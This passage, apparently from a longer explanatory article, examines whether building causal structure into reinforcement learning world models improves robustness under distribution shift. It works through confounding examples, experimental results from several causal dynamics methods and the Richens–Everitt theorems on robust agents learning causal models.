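# Do causal world models make learned agents more robust outside their training distribution?

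## World models, causal models and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game or a system that recommends medical treatments. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. These agents often perform well under the conditions of their training and much worse when those conditions change. Some researchers propose building the agent around a model of cause and effect in its environment, reasoning that causal mechanisms tend to hold when correlations break down. Researchers disagree about whether this works and whether it achieves anything that ordinary training on varied data does not.

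### Agents with and without a world model

A model-free agent learns which actions bring reward without being trained to predict its environment. Applied Causal Inference's *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns how one state leads to the next, separately from learning how to act. The learned predictor, called a world model, predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The agent can use it to test a plan before carrying it out. It predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the following state, and so on to the end of the plan.

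An agent with a camera receives pixels rather than named variables. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes world models for such agents as compressing observations into a latent state, a shorter vector of numbers with no preassigned meanings, and predicting how that vector changes under the agent's actions. In the usual design, called an unstructured world model, every entry of the vector may influence every entry of the next vector. The survey *World Models* (2026) argues that in such a tangled representation, changing one action can alter the whole latent state, whereas a real intervention affects only what is causally downstream of it.

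A causal world model represents which variables directly influence which others, so that it can predict the effect of changing one of them. Designers often impose this structure with a mask, a matrix that restricts the inputs used to predict each variable to its supposed causes. If the causes are unknown, causal discovery infers the graph of these influences from data, by running independence tests or fitting a sparse model. The graph can be wrong in either case. Some designs use normalizing flows, invertible neural networks that turn simple noise into data and give the exact probability of each data point.

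### Structural causal models and interventions

*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) defines a causal world model as a learned approximation of a structural causal model (SCM), with the agent's actions as interventions on it. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) take their formal definition of an SCM from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four parts: variables inside the model, background variables whose values come from outside it, a function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function, written v ← f(pa, u), computes a variable (v) from its direct causes, or "parents" (pa), and its own background variables (u).

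The arrow in v ← f(pa, u) means that v depends on pa and u, but they do not depend on v. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. X then no longer depends on its usual causes but still influences its effects. So P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, can differ from P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y when somebody sets X to x.

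A hard intervention fixes a variable's value. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also defines soft interventions, which change the probability distribution of a variable given its causes, for example by adding noise to the variable.

The two distributions differ when there is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without one causing the other. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a clinic. Patients' ages, U, are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and physicians give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. Patients recover if U is below 0.4 on treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ on treatment 1. If Δ is 0.2, treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and treatment 1 would cure 20%. But in the clinic's records, 25% of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment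 0 does, because their ages are all 0.8 or above. An agent that learned from these records without the ages would choose the worse treatment.

### What can change between training and use

Robustness means little unless we specify what changes between training and use. Any such change is a distribution shift, and four kinds matter here. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives driving examples of three. The fourth example, for behaviour, follows the same pattern.

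| Shift | What changes | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The policy that chooses the actions | A model trained on careful drivers must predict for reckless ones |
| Transition rule | How a state and an action produce the next state | A different road surface |
| Layout | The arrangement from which an episode starts | A different city |
| Observation | What the sensors report for a given state | Different weather or light |

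The survey represents such changes with a context, a variable that stays fixed within an episode and differs between episodes. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same scheme, in which the context affects the transition function, observation function, initial state and reward, and test contexts come from a different distribution than training contexts. Changing the reward changes the agent's goal but not the environment's dynamics, so it does not test the world model's predictions.

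That scheme does not cover shifts in behaviour, because the environment can stay the same while a different policy acts in it. Yet causal arguments apply most directly to these shifts. A world model is meant to predict the results of actions other than those in its training data, so planning with one produces a behaviour shift.

Many distribution shifts are interventions. Richens and Everitt treat changes to the initial conditions or the transition function as interventions, but note that changes to the set of variables that make up the environment and selection bias in the data do not fit naturally. Moving a wall is therefore an intervention on a variable the model already has, while adding a kind of object that never occurred in training changes the set of variables.

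The usual test of robustness is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training before it meets the new conditions. Researchers report the reward it earns there and often the generalisation gap, which is the training reward minus the test reward. The gap alone can mislead because, according to the survey, a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero.

"Recovery" can refer to two different abilities. State recovery is inferring the true variables of the environment from what the agent observes, such as a car's position and speed from a blurred image. When the observations are not enough to determine those variables, the agent can hold a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden variables that it updates with each observation. Recovery after a disturbance is returning to a workable course after being pushed into unfamiliar states, such as when a gust turns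 the car sideways. Evidence for one ability is not evidence for the other, because an agent may locate the car to the centimetre and still be unable to steer out of a skid, while a simple stabilising controller may correct the skid without estimating the car's position.

### A confounded action, worked through

In a small example, we can calculate exactly how a behaviour shift affects an ordinary predictive model. Let U be a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and variance 1. An expert observes U and takes the action A = U. The result is Y = A + 2U + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of everything else. The logs contain A and Y but not U.

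A model trained on these logs to predict Y from A learns the average result among the cases where the action was a. In every such case U was also a, so

E[Y | A = a] = a + 2a = 3a.

Now an agent chooses the action without knowing U. Its choice has no connection with U, which keeps its mean of zero, and so

E[Y | do(A = a)] = a.

When the agent chooses a = 2, the model predicts a result of 6, but the agent gets 2 on average. A larger log only makes the estimated slope of 3 more precise. The prediction is right for the expert, whose actions of 2 are followed by results of about 6, but wrong when someone else chooses the actions.

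Randomising some of the logged actions weakens the link between A and U. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, calls the share of randomness the interventional strength, σ. With probability 1 − σ the action comes from the expert, and with probability σ it comes from an independent random process. Suppose the random actions are also standard normal draws. Expert actions and random actions then have the same distribution, so the value a gives no clue to which kind it is. Among the cases with A = a, a share 1 − σ has U = a and the remainder has U averaging zero. The average of U is (1 − σ)a, and the model learns

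E[Y | A = a] = [1 + 2(1 − σ)]a.

The slope is 3 at σ = 0, 2 at σ = 0.5 and 1 at σ = 1, so the prediction for a = 2 falls from 6 to 4 to the correct value of 2. Half-random data remove half of the bias, but if the model never receives U, only fully random actions remove all of it.

The problem is much easier if the model also receives U as an input. It still fails at σ = 0, because A and U are equal in every record, so the equations Y = A + 2U, Y = 3A and Y = 3U fit equally well. At any σ above 0, A and U differ in some records, and with enough data a plain regression on both inputs recovers the coefficients 1 and 2. Averaging over U then gives the correct answer, a. But in this linear case, the regression needs about fifty times as many records at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 1 for the same precision, because the variance of the estimated effect of A is proportional to 1/[σ(2 − σ)] for a given number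 of records.

### When prediction and intervention coincide

The regression that got the right answer contained no causal graph. It had the variable that drove the expert's choice, and some variation in the actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove the general form of the first requirement. If the observed variables X include all the direct causes of the action A, then

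P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a).

An intervention on A removes the arrows that point into A. Once the variables those arrows start from are known, removing the arrows doesn't change the prediction.

In their example, a hockey player shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal. He scores only if both conditions hold and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy half of the time. A coach who doesn't know the player's condition but sees him shoot from close range can infer that he is healthy, and so puts the chance of a goal at 1/2. If the coach instead orders a shot from close range, the player is healthy only half of the time, so the chance is 1/4. A player who knows he is healthy puts the chance at 1/2 whether he chooses to shoot or is ordered to.

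The second requirement is coverage, meaning that the data must include each action under each condition. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a door controlled by two buttons. A light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise; button A opens the door on red, and button B opens it on green. A colour-blind learner who watches another colour-blind person try both buttons will find that A works 60% of the time and B 40%, which is the correct causal answer. Watching somebody who can see the light may mislead the learner, since both buttons could appear to work every time. If that person also reports the colour, the learner can work out each button's success rate under each colour, then average those rates, weighted by how often each colour occurs. But this works only if the person sometimes presses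 the wrong button, because otherwise the data don't show what A does on green or what B does on red.

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent that learns from its own actions generally meets the first requirement, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. The result extends to the action values that model-free agents learn, so these can also correctly predict the effects of interventions. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion for sequence models, which include language models. It concludes that conditioning on past actions does not lead to wrong inferences when there are no hidden confounders. Learning from someone else's records can also be safe, as it was for the Go program AlphaGo, which started from the games of human masters, because Go has no hidden information. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), the later,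 published version of Schulte and Poupart's analysis, uses a different test, which is whether the learner could itself execute the policy that generated the data.

Even an agent's own data can mislead its world model if the policy used information that the model lacks. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) considers models that receive less information than the policy does, which is a common way to save computation when the observations are images. In its example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. Suppose a model predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone and is trained on an agent that mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. It will associate "visit the forest,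 hug" with a reward near 1, although always hugging gives an average of 0.25. If staying at home gives 0.6, an agent that plans with this model will still go to the forest, where even the best policy averages only 0.5. The bear is a confounder for the model, although the agent saw it, because it affected both the agent's action and the reward.

So where nothing unobserved drives both action and outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions, an ordinary predictive model already learns the interventional answer. Explicit causal structure can then help with robustness in fewer ways. One is modularity: if the direct effect of A in the worked example changed from 1 to −1, a model that stored the two effects separately would have one number to relearn. Sample efficiency is closely related, and Schölkopf and colleagues expect a causal model to need fewer examples in a new environment because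 most of its parts carry over. They also expect causal knowledge to hold beyond the range of the training data, which is extrapolation. Whether learned causal models deliver these advantages, and whether unstructured networks acquire them anyway, are empirical questions. (An SCM can also answer hindsight questions, such as whether a player who missed would have scored by passing instead. Schulte and Poupart show that conditional probabilities cannot settle these even when the agent learns from its own actions, but they concern the past.)

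### The comparison that the question requires

The claim that predicting the environment helps an agent is easily confused with the claim that representing the environment's causal structure helps. A trial that compares a causal world model only with a model-free agent cannot separate the two effects, because the causal model both predicts the environment and represents its causal structure. Separating them requires comparing a model-free agent, an unstructured world model and a causal world model, all with the same data and observations. The difference between the first two measures the value of prediction, and the difference between the last two measures the value of causal structure.

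*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint on agents built from language models, uses a similar design. It compares an agent that does no explicit world-model reasoning, one that predicts from observed trajectories without causal structure, and one that uses causal dependencies recovered from the responses to interventions. Another version receives the true causal graph, which separates the benefit of correct structure from the effect of errors in discovering it. The match is imperfect because a language model without an explicit world model has still been trained extensively to predict, so it is not a model-free agent in the sense used here.

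## The case for building causal structure into an agent

The case for causal structure rests largely on modularity. Advocates claim that an environment runs on many separate mechanisms and that a new road surface or a broken light alters only one or two of them, so a modular model has little to relearn. In an unstructured world model, the same change may spoil predictions about everything. Advocates also claim that unstructured learners pick up correlations that no longer hold once the agent acts for itself.

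### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf and colleagues call the underlying idea the Independent Causal Mechanisms principle. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) defines it as the principle that a system's variables come from autonomous modules that neither inform nor influence one another. The Sparse Mechanism Shift hypothesis, which follows from this principle, is that natural distribution shifts usually involve changes in only a few mechanisms.

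A causal graph splits the joint distribution of the variables into one factor per mechanism,

p(x₁, …, x_d) = p(x₁ | pa₁) × … × p(x_d | pa_d),

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of xᵢ. An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's factor. Other ways of splitting the same distribution lack this property. Suppose it rains on 20% of days in one city, and the roads are wet on 90% of days with rain and 10% of days without. In a second city it rains on 60% of days, and rain wets the roads just as before. A model that stores the chance of rain and the effect of rain on roads has one number to change. A model that stores the chance of a wet road and infers rain from it must change all three of its numbers. The chance of a wet road rises from 26% to 58%, the chance of rain given a wet road from 69% to 93%, and the chance of rain given a dry road from 3% to 14%. Both models describe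 the first city equally well, so data from that city alone don't reveal which will be cheaper to adapt.

Whether a shift is sparse depends on the choice of variables. Nightfall changes almost every pixel of a camera image, but it may change only one variable in a model that represents the light level. Schölkopf and colleagues compare types of models and list causal models, but not purely statistical ones, as able to predict under distribution shifts. However, they give only statistical models a plain "yes" for being learnable from data. They give causal models a question mark, because learning them frequently requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene.

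### Causal confusion

A well-known failure of learning without causal structure comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from images. If the images include the dashboard, they show a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light predicts it well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recordings of the human. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network that relies on it won't start braking for a pedestrian. The same network would drive well if it were trained with the dashboard masked out.

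To test for the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations. The networks in each pair were identical except that one also received the expert's previous action as input. The tasks were MountainCar (a car too weak to climb a hill directly must rock back and forth), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. The network with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the other network or never reached it, although in Pong it was better at predicting unseen expert actions.

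"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" points to the same pattern in other researchers' driving results from the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions, 6.49 against 3.38.

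When the imitator takes over from the expert, the link between the right action and the brake light changes, but the link between the right action and the pedestrian stays the same. A policy that depends only on the true causes of the expert's actions should therefore still work. With n input variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, too many to train a network for each. de Haan and colleagues instead train a single network with a random subset of the inputs hidden, and give it an extra input that marks which ones are hidden. They then run the policy with different subsets visible, fit a linear regression of reward on which inputs were visible, and keep the inputs that increase reward.

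On MountainCar and Hopper, this method identified the correct causes within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses no causal graph, matched the causal method's reward on Hopper but took about 1,500 episodes. It never did better than chance on the Atari games.

Later work treats causal confusion as a practical problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues tested their method in simplified environments with the misleading variable added by hand. It studies a common case that arises naturally, in which an imitator that sees past observations learns to repeat the expert's last action. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as common, and uses human gaze data to steer the network away from irrelevant details.

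An imitator is especially vulnerable because it never sees the results of its own choices during training. An agent that learned by driving would soon discover that waiting for the brake light leads to crashes. A world model trained on someone else's records has the imitator's weakness too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained only on rainy days. It predicts that the car will slow down when the wipers come on, so an agent planning with it might use the wipers as a brake.

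### Building a causal dynamics model

Researchers build causal world models to exclude false links between variables. They choose the variables, find which current variables and actions influence each next variable, and fit one small network per variable, with a mask that hides the inputs that don't influence it. The agent then uses the resulting model to plan or to train a policy. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) shows how each step can work, using a method called Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL).

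CDL receives its variables in advance, such as the coordinates and colour of each object. Wang and colleagues assume that these variables describe the state completely, that each one influences its own next value, and that none influences another within a single time step. They also assume that the next values are independent given the current state and action, an assumption that may fail for images. They further assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Two influences that cancelled exactly would violate this assumption.

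Under these assumptions, one test settles each possible arrow. To check whether variable i influences variable j, CDL makes two predictions of j's next value. One uses the action and the whole current state, and the other leaves out i. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two predictions give to what actually happened:

CMI(i → j) = E[log p(next sʲ | a, s) − log p(next sʲ | a, s without sⁱ)].

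If i adds nothing to the prediction, the two probabilities are equal and the CMI is zero. CDL draws an arrow from i to j if the CMI reaches a chosen threshold.

The test depends on varied data, just as an ordinary regression does. Suppose j's next value is its current value, plus half of i, plus noise with variance 1, and all quantities are normally distributed. If i has variance 1 and is independent of the other inputs, leaving it out raises the variance of the prediction error from 1 to 1.25, so the CMI is ½ ln 1.25, or about 0.11. But if the other inputs nearly determine i, leaving a variance of only 0.01 unexplained, the CMI falls to about 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues use in some environments, the test would then delete a real cause. In the earlier example of the expert who always chooses A = U, each variable is redundant given the other, so the test would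 detect no influence from either.

Training a separate network for every pair of variables would take d² networks for d variables. CDL uses d networks and changes their masks:

1. It turns the action and each current variable into separate lists of numbers, called feature vectors.
2. It sets the vectors of hidden inputs to minus infinity.
3. It takes the largest value at each position across all the vectors. A hidden input can never supply the largest value, so it has no effect.
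4. It passes the result to a small network, which outputs a probability distribution for the next value of one variable.

The same network can predict from all inputs, all but one, or only the causes found so far. Training improves all three predictions together, with the omitted input chosen at random.

CDL can also train a policy to collect the data. This policy earns a reward wherever the prediction from all inputs is more accurate than the prediction from the supposed causes, because that suggests an error in the graph. The finished graph divides the variables into those the agent's actions can influence, other variables that influence those, and the rest, such as a clock on the wall. CDL discards the rest and learns to predict the task's reward from the remaining variables. To plan, it samples action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them.

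### How well Causal Dynamics Learning worked

Wang and colleagues' chemical environment contains ten objects, each with two coordinates and a colour, making 30 variables. Changing one object's colour triggers changes in the objects downstream of it in a hidden graph, and positions have no effect on colours. The manipulation environment has 23 state variables. In it, a simulated robot arm works at a table with a movable block, a fixed block, a block that moves at random and three drifting markers that touch nothing.

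CDL classified between 99.1% and 100% of the possible arrows correctly in the chemical environment and 90.2% in the manipulation environment. But most of the possible arrows in the manipulation environment are absent from the true graph, and CDL found only 61% of those present, often missing rare interactions such as the arm hitting the fixed block. Wang and colleagues also scored each graph at the threshold that best matched the true graph, but someone using the method on a new problem would not have the true graph to choose a threshold.

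The experiments compared CDL's predictions with those of three unstructured world models: a single large network, a set of separate networks without masks, and a graph neural network, which passes information between all pairs of objects. The fourth baseline was another causal world model, which learned its mask under a penalty for each input it used. No model-free agent was included, so the experiments test the value of structure but not of prediction.

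For the shifted test, the researchers replaced the irrelevant values, which were object positions in the chemical environment and marker positions in the manipulation environment. All the models predicted about equally well in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones the accuracy of the unstructured models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex environments. CDL's accuracy stayed about the same. CDL also earned the most reward in shifted versions of tasks such as matching colours and lifting or stacking blocks.

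The main chemical test was extreme, raising the standard deviation of positions from 0.01 in training to 1,000. A model that correctly ignores positions passes however far they move. The graph neural network did about as well as CDL at a standard deviation of 100 with one hidden graph, and at 10 with the other two. But in the manipulation environment, where the markers normally stay within half a unit of the table's centre in each direction, a standard deviation of 1 was enough to degrade its predictions severely.

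Causal structure offers no such protection when every variable affects every other. Wang and colleagues also tested CDL on a five-by-five grid where five objects of different weights push and block one another. Each of the ten coordinates depends on all the others, so CDL correctly learned a complete graph and had no advantage over an unstructured model. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses a CMI test and selects a minimal set of variables for each task, but like CDL it requires the variables to be specified in advance.

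### Learning from a fixed log

CDL can gather new data to check a doubtful arrow. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed log, and Zhu and colleagues designed FOCUS for this setting. Their argument for it begins with a linear model. Let y = βx, where x is the only cause of y, and suppose that a spurious variable z always equals γx in the log. Then for any number λ, the equation

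y = (β − λγ)x + λz

fits the log exactly as well as the true one. Training methods often choose among such solutions by penalising large weights, which tends to spread the weight over both inputs. If z later departs from γx, the prediction is wrong by λ(z − γx).

Zhu and colleagues show that each spurious input raises the bound on the prediction error by X_max |λ| (|γ| + 1), where X_max is the largest magnitude a data value can have. With their way of setting the penalty, λ lies between −½ and ½. They also bound the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value, and this bound grows with the share of spurious inputs. These are upper bounds for linear models, so spurious inputs may do less harm in an actual model. The comparison also favours causal models, because its best case is a causal graph with no mistakes.

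FOCUS takes the measured state variables as given and looks for causal links between them with a kernel-based independence test, which assumes no particular form for the relation between variables. Because the future can't cause the past, the order of events determines the direction of each link and reduces the number of tests needed. FOCUS then turns the p-values into a mask on the world model and trains a policy in the masked model. Zhu and colleagues report that on two benchmarks FOCUS outperformed both offline methods with unstructured world models and causal methods built for online learning. A later study uses FOCUS as a baseline.

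### Learning the graph while pursuing goals

An agent acting at random may never hold a key beside a locked door, and without data from such moments no test can show that the key matters. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces GRADER, a method that alternates between acting and causal discovery. In each round, GRADER plans towards a goal with its current model, adds the new data, repeats the independence tests and retrains a separate network to predict each variable from its inferred causes. A better policy reaches more informative states, and data from those states improve the causal graph, which in turn improves the policy. GRADER receives the true state variables in advance.

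Ding and colleagues tested it on three tasks: stacking objects to match a pattern, unlocking doors, and staging collisions between simulated cars and pedestrians. The "spurious" tests removed a coincidence that had held throughout training, such as objects of the same shape always having the same colour, or the key always lying in the same row as the door. The "larger" tests set goals with more parts than in training, such as stacking five objects instead of at most two. The dynamics stayed the same, but the larger goals tested the world model's predictions because they led the agent into unfamiliar combinations of variables.

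The table gives the average test reward for GRADER and three of the methods compared with it. SAC is a model-free agent, PETS plans with an unstructured world model, and "all arrows" is a version of GRADER in which every network receives every input.

| Task and test | SAC | PETS | All arrows | GRADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, unchanged | 34.7 | 97.2 | 92.9 | 95.6 |
| Stack, spurious | 22.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 97.6 |
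| Stack, larger | 31.7 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 93.7 |
| Unlock, unchanged | 0.1 | 59.5 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| Unlock, spurious | 0.0 | 20.6 | 18.3 | 61.4 |
| Unlock, larger | 0.4 | 28.3 | 53.7 | 82.1 |
| Crash, unchanged | 22.5 | 52.3 | 69.8 | 91.5 |
| Crash, spurious | 18.6 | 44.6 | 52.6 | 84.3 |
| Crash, larger | 6.7 | 37.1 | 42.0 | 84.7 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the graph, because the systems are otherwise the same. Averaged over the three tasks, the learned graph adds about 8 points in the unchanged tests, 29 in the spurious tests and 30 in the larger ones. This matches advocates' prediction that structure matters most when conditions change. The gap between SAC and the world models is harder to interpret because rewards were very sparse in Unlock and Crash, which hurts an agent that learns from reward alone.

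Other comparisons show that a graph's usefulness depends on the data it is learned from and on how the agent learns its policy. One baseline received the true graph but learned its policy by imitating an expert, and it scored 15.8 in the spurious Crash test, slightly below SAC. A version of GRADER that used only data from random behaviour scored 11.7 in the larger Unlock test, while the version with all arrows scored 53.7. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the poor graph it learned. They also acknowledge that their method scales badly with the number of variables. In a separate test with ten coloured nodes, the learned graphs differed from the true ones by between 2.4 and 7.0 arrows on average.

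### Relearning only the mechanisms that changed

Variational Causal Dynamics (VCD) applies the sparse-shift argument most directly, by training on several environments and looking for the mechanisms that differ between them. It also learns its own variables, from images or from scrambled coordinates. Lei and colleagues give it two masks. One selects the causes of each variable, as in CDL. The other has an entry R for each variable in each environment, which is 0 if the variable follows the shared mechanism and 1 if that environment needs its own. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes every arrow and every changed mechanism, so VCD marks a mechanism as changed only where this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. In a new environment, VCD keeps the graph and the shared mechanisms, infers which entries of R should be 1, and trains new networks only for those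 variables.

Lei and colleagues tested VCD on a simulation of four particles that attract or repel one another in two dimensions, which gives eight position coordinates. The agent's action is a force on one particle. They trained VCD on 2,000 trajectories from the normal environment and 2,000 from each of five altered ones, with changes such as a heavier particle or a missing spring. The two baselines were unstructured world models, one shared by all environments and the other with separate dynamics for each.

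With scrambled coordinates, VCD predicted the training environments about as well as the separate models, and with images it predicted them better than both baselines. The researchers then introduced a new environment that constrained one particle's movement. Given few trajectories from it, VCD predicted much more accurately than the baselines, which overfitted. With scrambled coordinates, VCD needed only one trajectory to identify the one variable whose mechanism had changed.

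This supports the claim that modular models adapt from less data, at least when shifts are of the kind the hypothesis describes. The method assumes that an altered environment keeps the same graph and changes only the strength or form of some influences. It also assumes that the sensors work as before, so it does not cover new weather or lighting. The experiments measured prediction error and included no rewards, so they do not show whether VCD would help an agent act better.

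### Newer designs

A more recent method, C-MBPO, extends causal structure to the reward. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025) use independence tests to find the causes of both the next state and the reward. They fit networks that predict each from its causes, then use these networks to simulate experience, which gradually replaces real experience in training the policy.

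Their experiment has two state variables, both given in advance: the position of a door, X, and the reading of a light that shows it, Z. In this illustrative setup, a lever moves the door. The reward depends only on X and is highest when X is 0. During training, Z equals X plus a little noise. The researchers compared C-MBPO with SAC, which is model-free, and with MBPO, which trains the same kind of policy using an unstructured world model. The highest possible average reward was 20 per episode.

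All three agents did well in the original environment, where SAC scored 18.61, MBPO 18.64 and C-MBPO 19.06. When the researchers fixed the light at 0, SAC fell to 17.64 and MBPO to 16.96, while C-MBPO stayed at 19.05. When they reversed the light, so that Z followed −X, SAC fell to 9.61 and MBPO to 1.30. In both changed environments, MBPO, which has an unstructured world model, did worse than SAC, which has none. Caron and colleagues explain that the false link between light and reward affected both MBPO's policy and the simulated experience that trained it. C-MBPO had correctly identified that the light influenced nothing else.

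These agents could observe every variable, so confounding by an unseen one can't explain the failures. The training data didn't cover cases where the light was far from the door, so some training with a broken light might have helped the other agents too.

Like CDL, FOCUS and GRADER, C-MBPO relies on a single causal graph, so a wrong arrow can distort every simulated step. Caron and colleagues suggest keeping a probability distribution over possible graphs instead. VCD already learns a probability for each arrow during training. A planner could draw several graphs from such a distribution, test each plan under all of them and prefer plans that work even if some arrows are wrong.

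A fixed graph also poorly represents influences that come and go. A robot's hand moves a cup only while gripping it, yet a fixed graph must always include the arrow from hand to cup. A meta-causal graph combines several causal graphs with a rule for which one applies in the current state. Each graph can be sparser, but the rule may select the wrong one in an unfamiliar state. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this problem in Neural Production Systems, an earlier model that selects one cause for each variable according to the current state. In one version of the chemical environment, that model's accuracy fell from 88.0% in familiar states to 35.7% in unfamiliar ones, while CDL, with its fixed graph, scored 97.3% in both.

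## The case that ordinary training is enough

Defenders of ordinary training argue that a standard network with varied enough experience acquires the causal knowledge it needs, so nobody has to build a causal graph into it. Their best theoretical support comes from "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models", in which Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that does well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

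### Three theorems about robust agents

The theorems concern an agent that sees some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the expected payoff of the best possible policy minus the expected payoff of its own policy. An experimenter changes the environment through local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, the experimenter might fix a variable at 0, add 3 to it or flip it from true to false. The experimenter can also choose among several interventions at random, or hide some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows which intervention is in force and chooses a policy in response.

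- Theorem 1 covers an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. Its policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff.
- Theorem 2 allows some regret. The reconstructed probabilities then contain errors, which grow in proportion to the regret when it is small, and the graph may lack weak causal links.
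- Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone who has the true causal model can work out the best policy under any of these interventions, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but never its average, and so never affects the best decision. Richens and Everitt also assume that the variables include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, because otherwise an agent could repeat one action everywhere without learning anything. The decision must also not change any environment variable that affects the payoff. This is true of classifying X-rays but not of driving a car.

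Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received the same treatment, which cures some diseases and has side effects. To do well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to adapt this way.

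### Reconstructing the model from an agent's bets

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden variable Y will be 0 or 1, and earns 1 if it is right. At first it bets on 1. The experimenter then announces that she will force Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If p is the probability that Y = 1 when nobody interferes, the probability is now (1 − q)p. An optimal agent switches its bet when this falls to one half. If it switches at q = 0.2, then

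(1 − 0.2)p = 0.5, so p = 0.625.

The experimenter has learned the probability that Y = 1 without ever observing Y.

The same method reveals causal links. Let X be the only other variable in the environment, also hidden. The experimenter holds X at 1, repeats the procedure and finds that the agent switches at q = 0.375, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. With X held at 0, the agent switches at about q = 0.09, which gives a probability of 0.55. X therefore influences Y. The undisturbed probability of 0.625 lies 30% of the way from 0.55 to 0.8, so X must equal 1 in 30% of cases. The experimenter can thus learn from the agent's bets how often X equals 1 and how it affects Y, although the payoff depends only on Y. The full proof applies this method first to the variables in the payoff, then to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

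Regret makes the estimate of p less precise. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may make the worse bet whenever the expected payoffs of the two bets differ by 0.05 or less, which happens when the probability that Y = 1 is between 0.475 and 0.525. A switch at q = 0.2 then shows only that p is between about 0.594 and 0.656. Halving the regret halves the width of this range. With regret of up to 0.05, the experimenter could not detect an effect of X that changed p by only 0.01, which is why the graph in Theorem 2 may lack weak links.

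Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables and a choice between two decisions. They allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference between the decisions' expected payoffs. The method still found the correct direction of the causal arrow about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers did not train any agents for this test. They calculated the best decision and chose at random between the two wherever the regret limit allowed either. The result supports the method but doesn't show whether training produces agents this good.

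### Why both sides can claim the theorem

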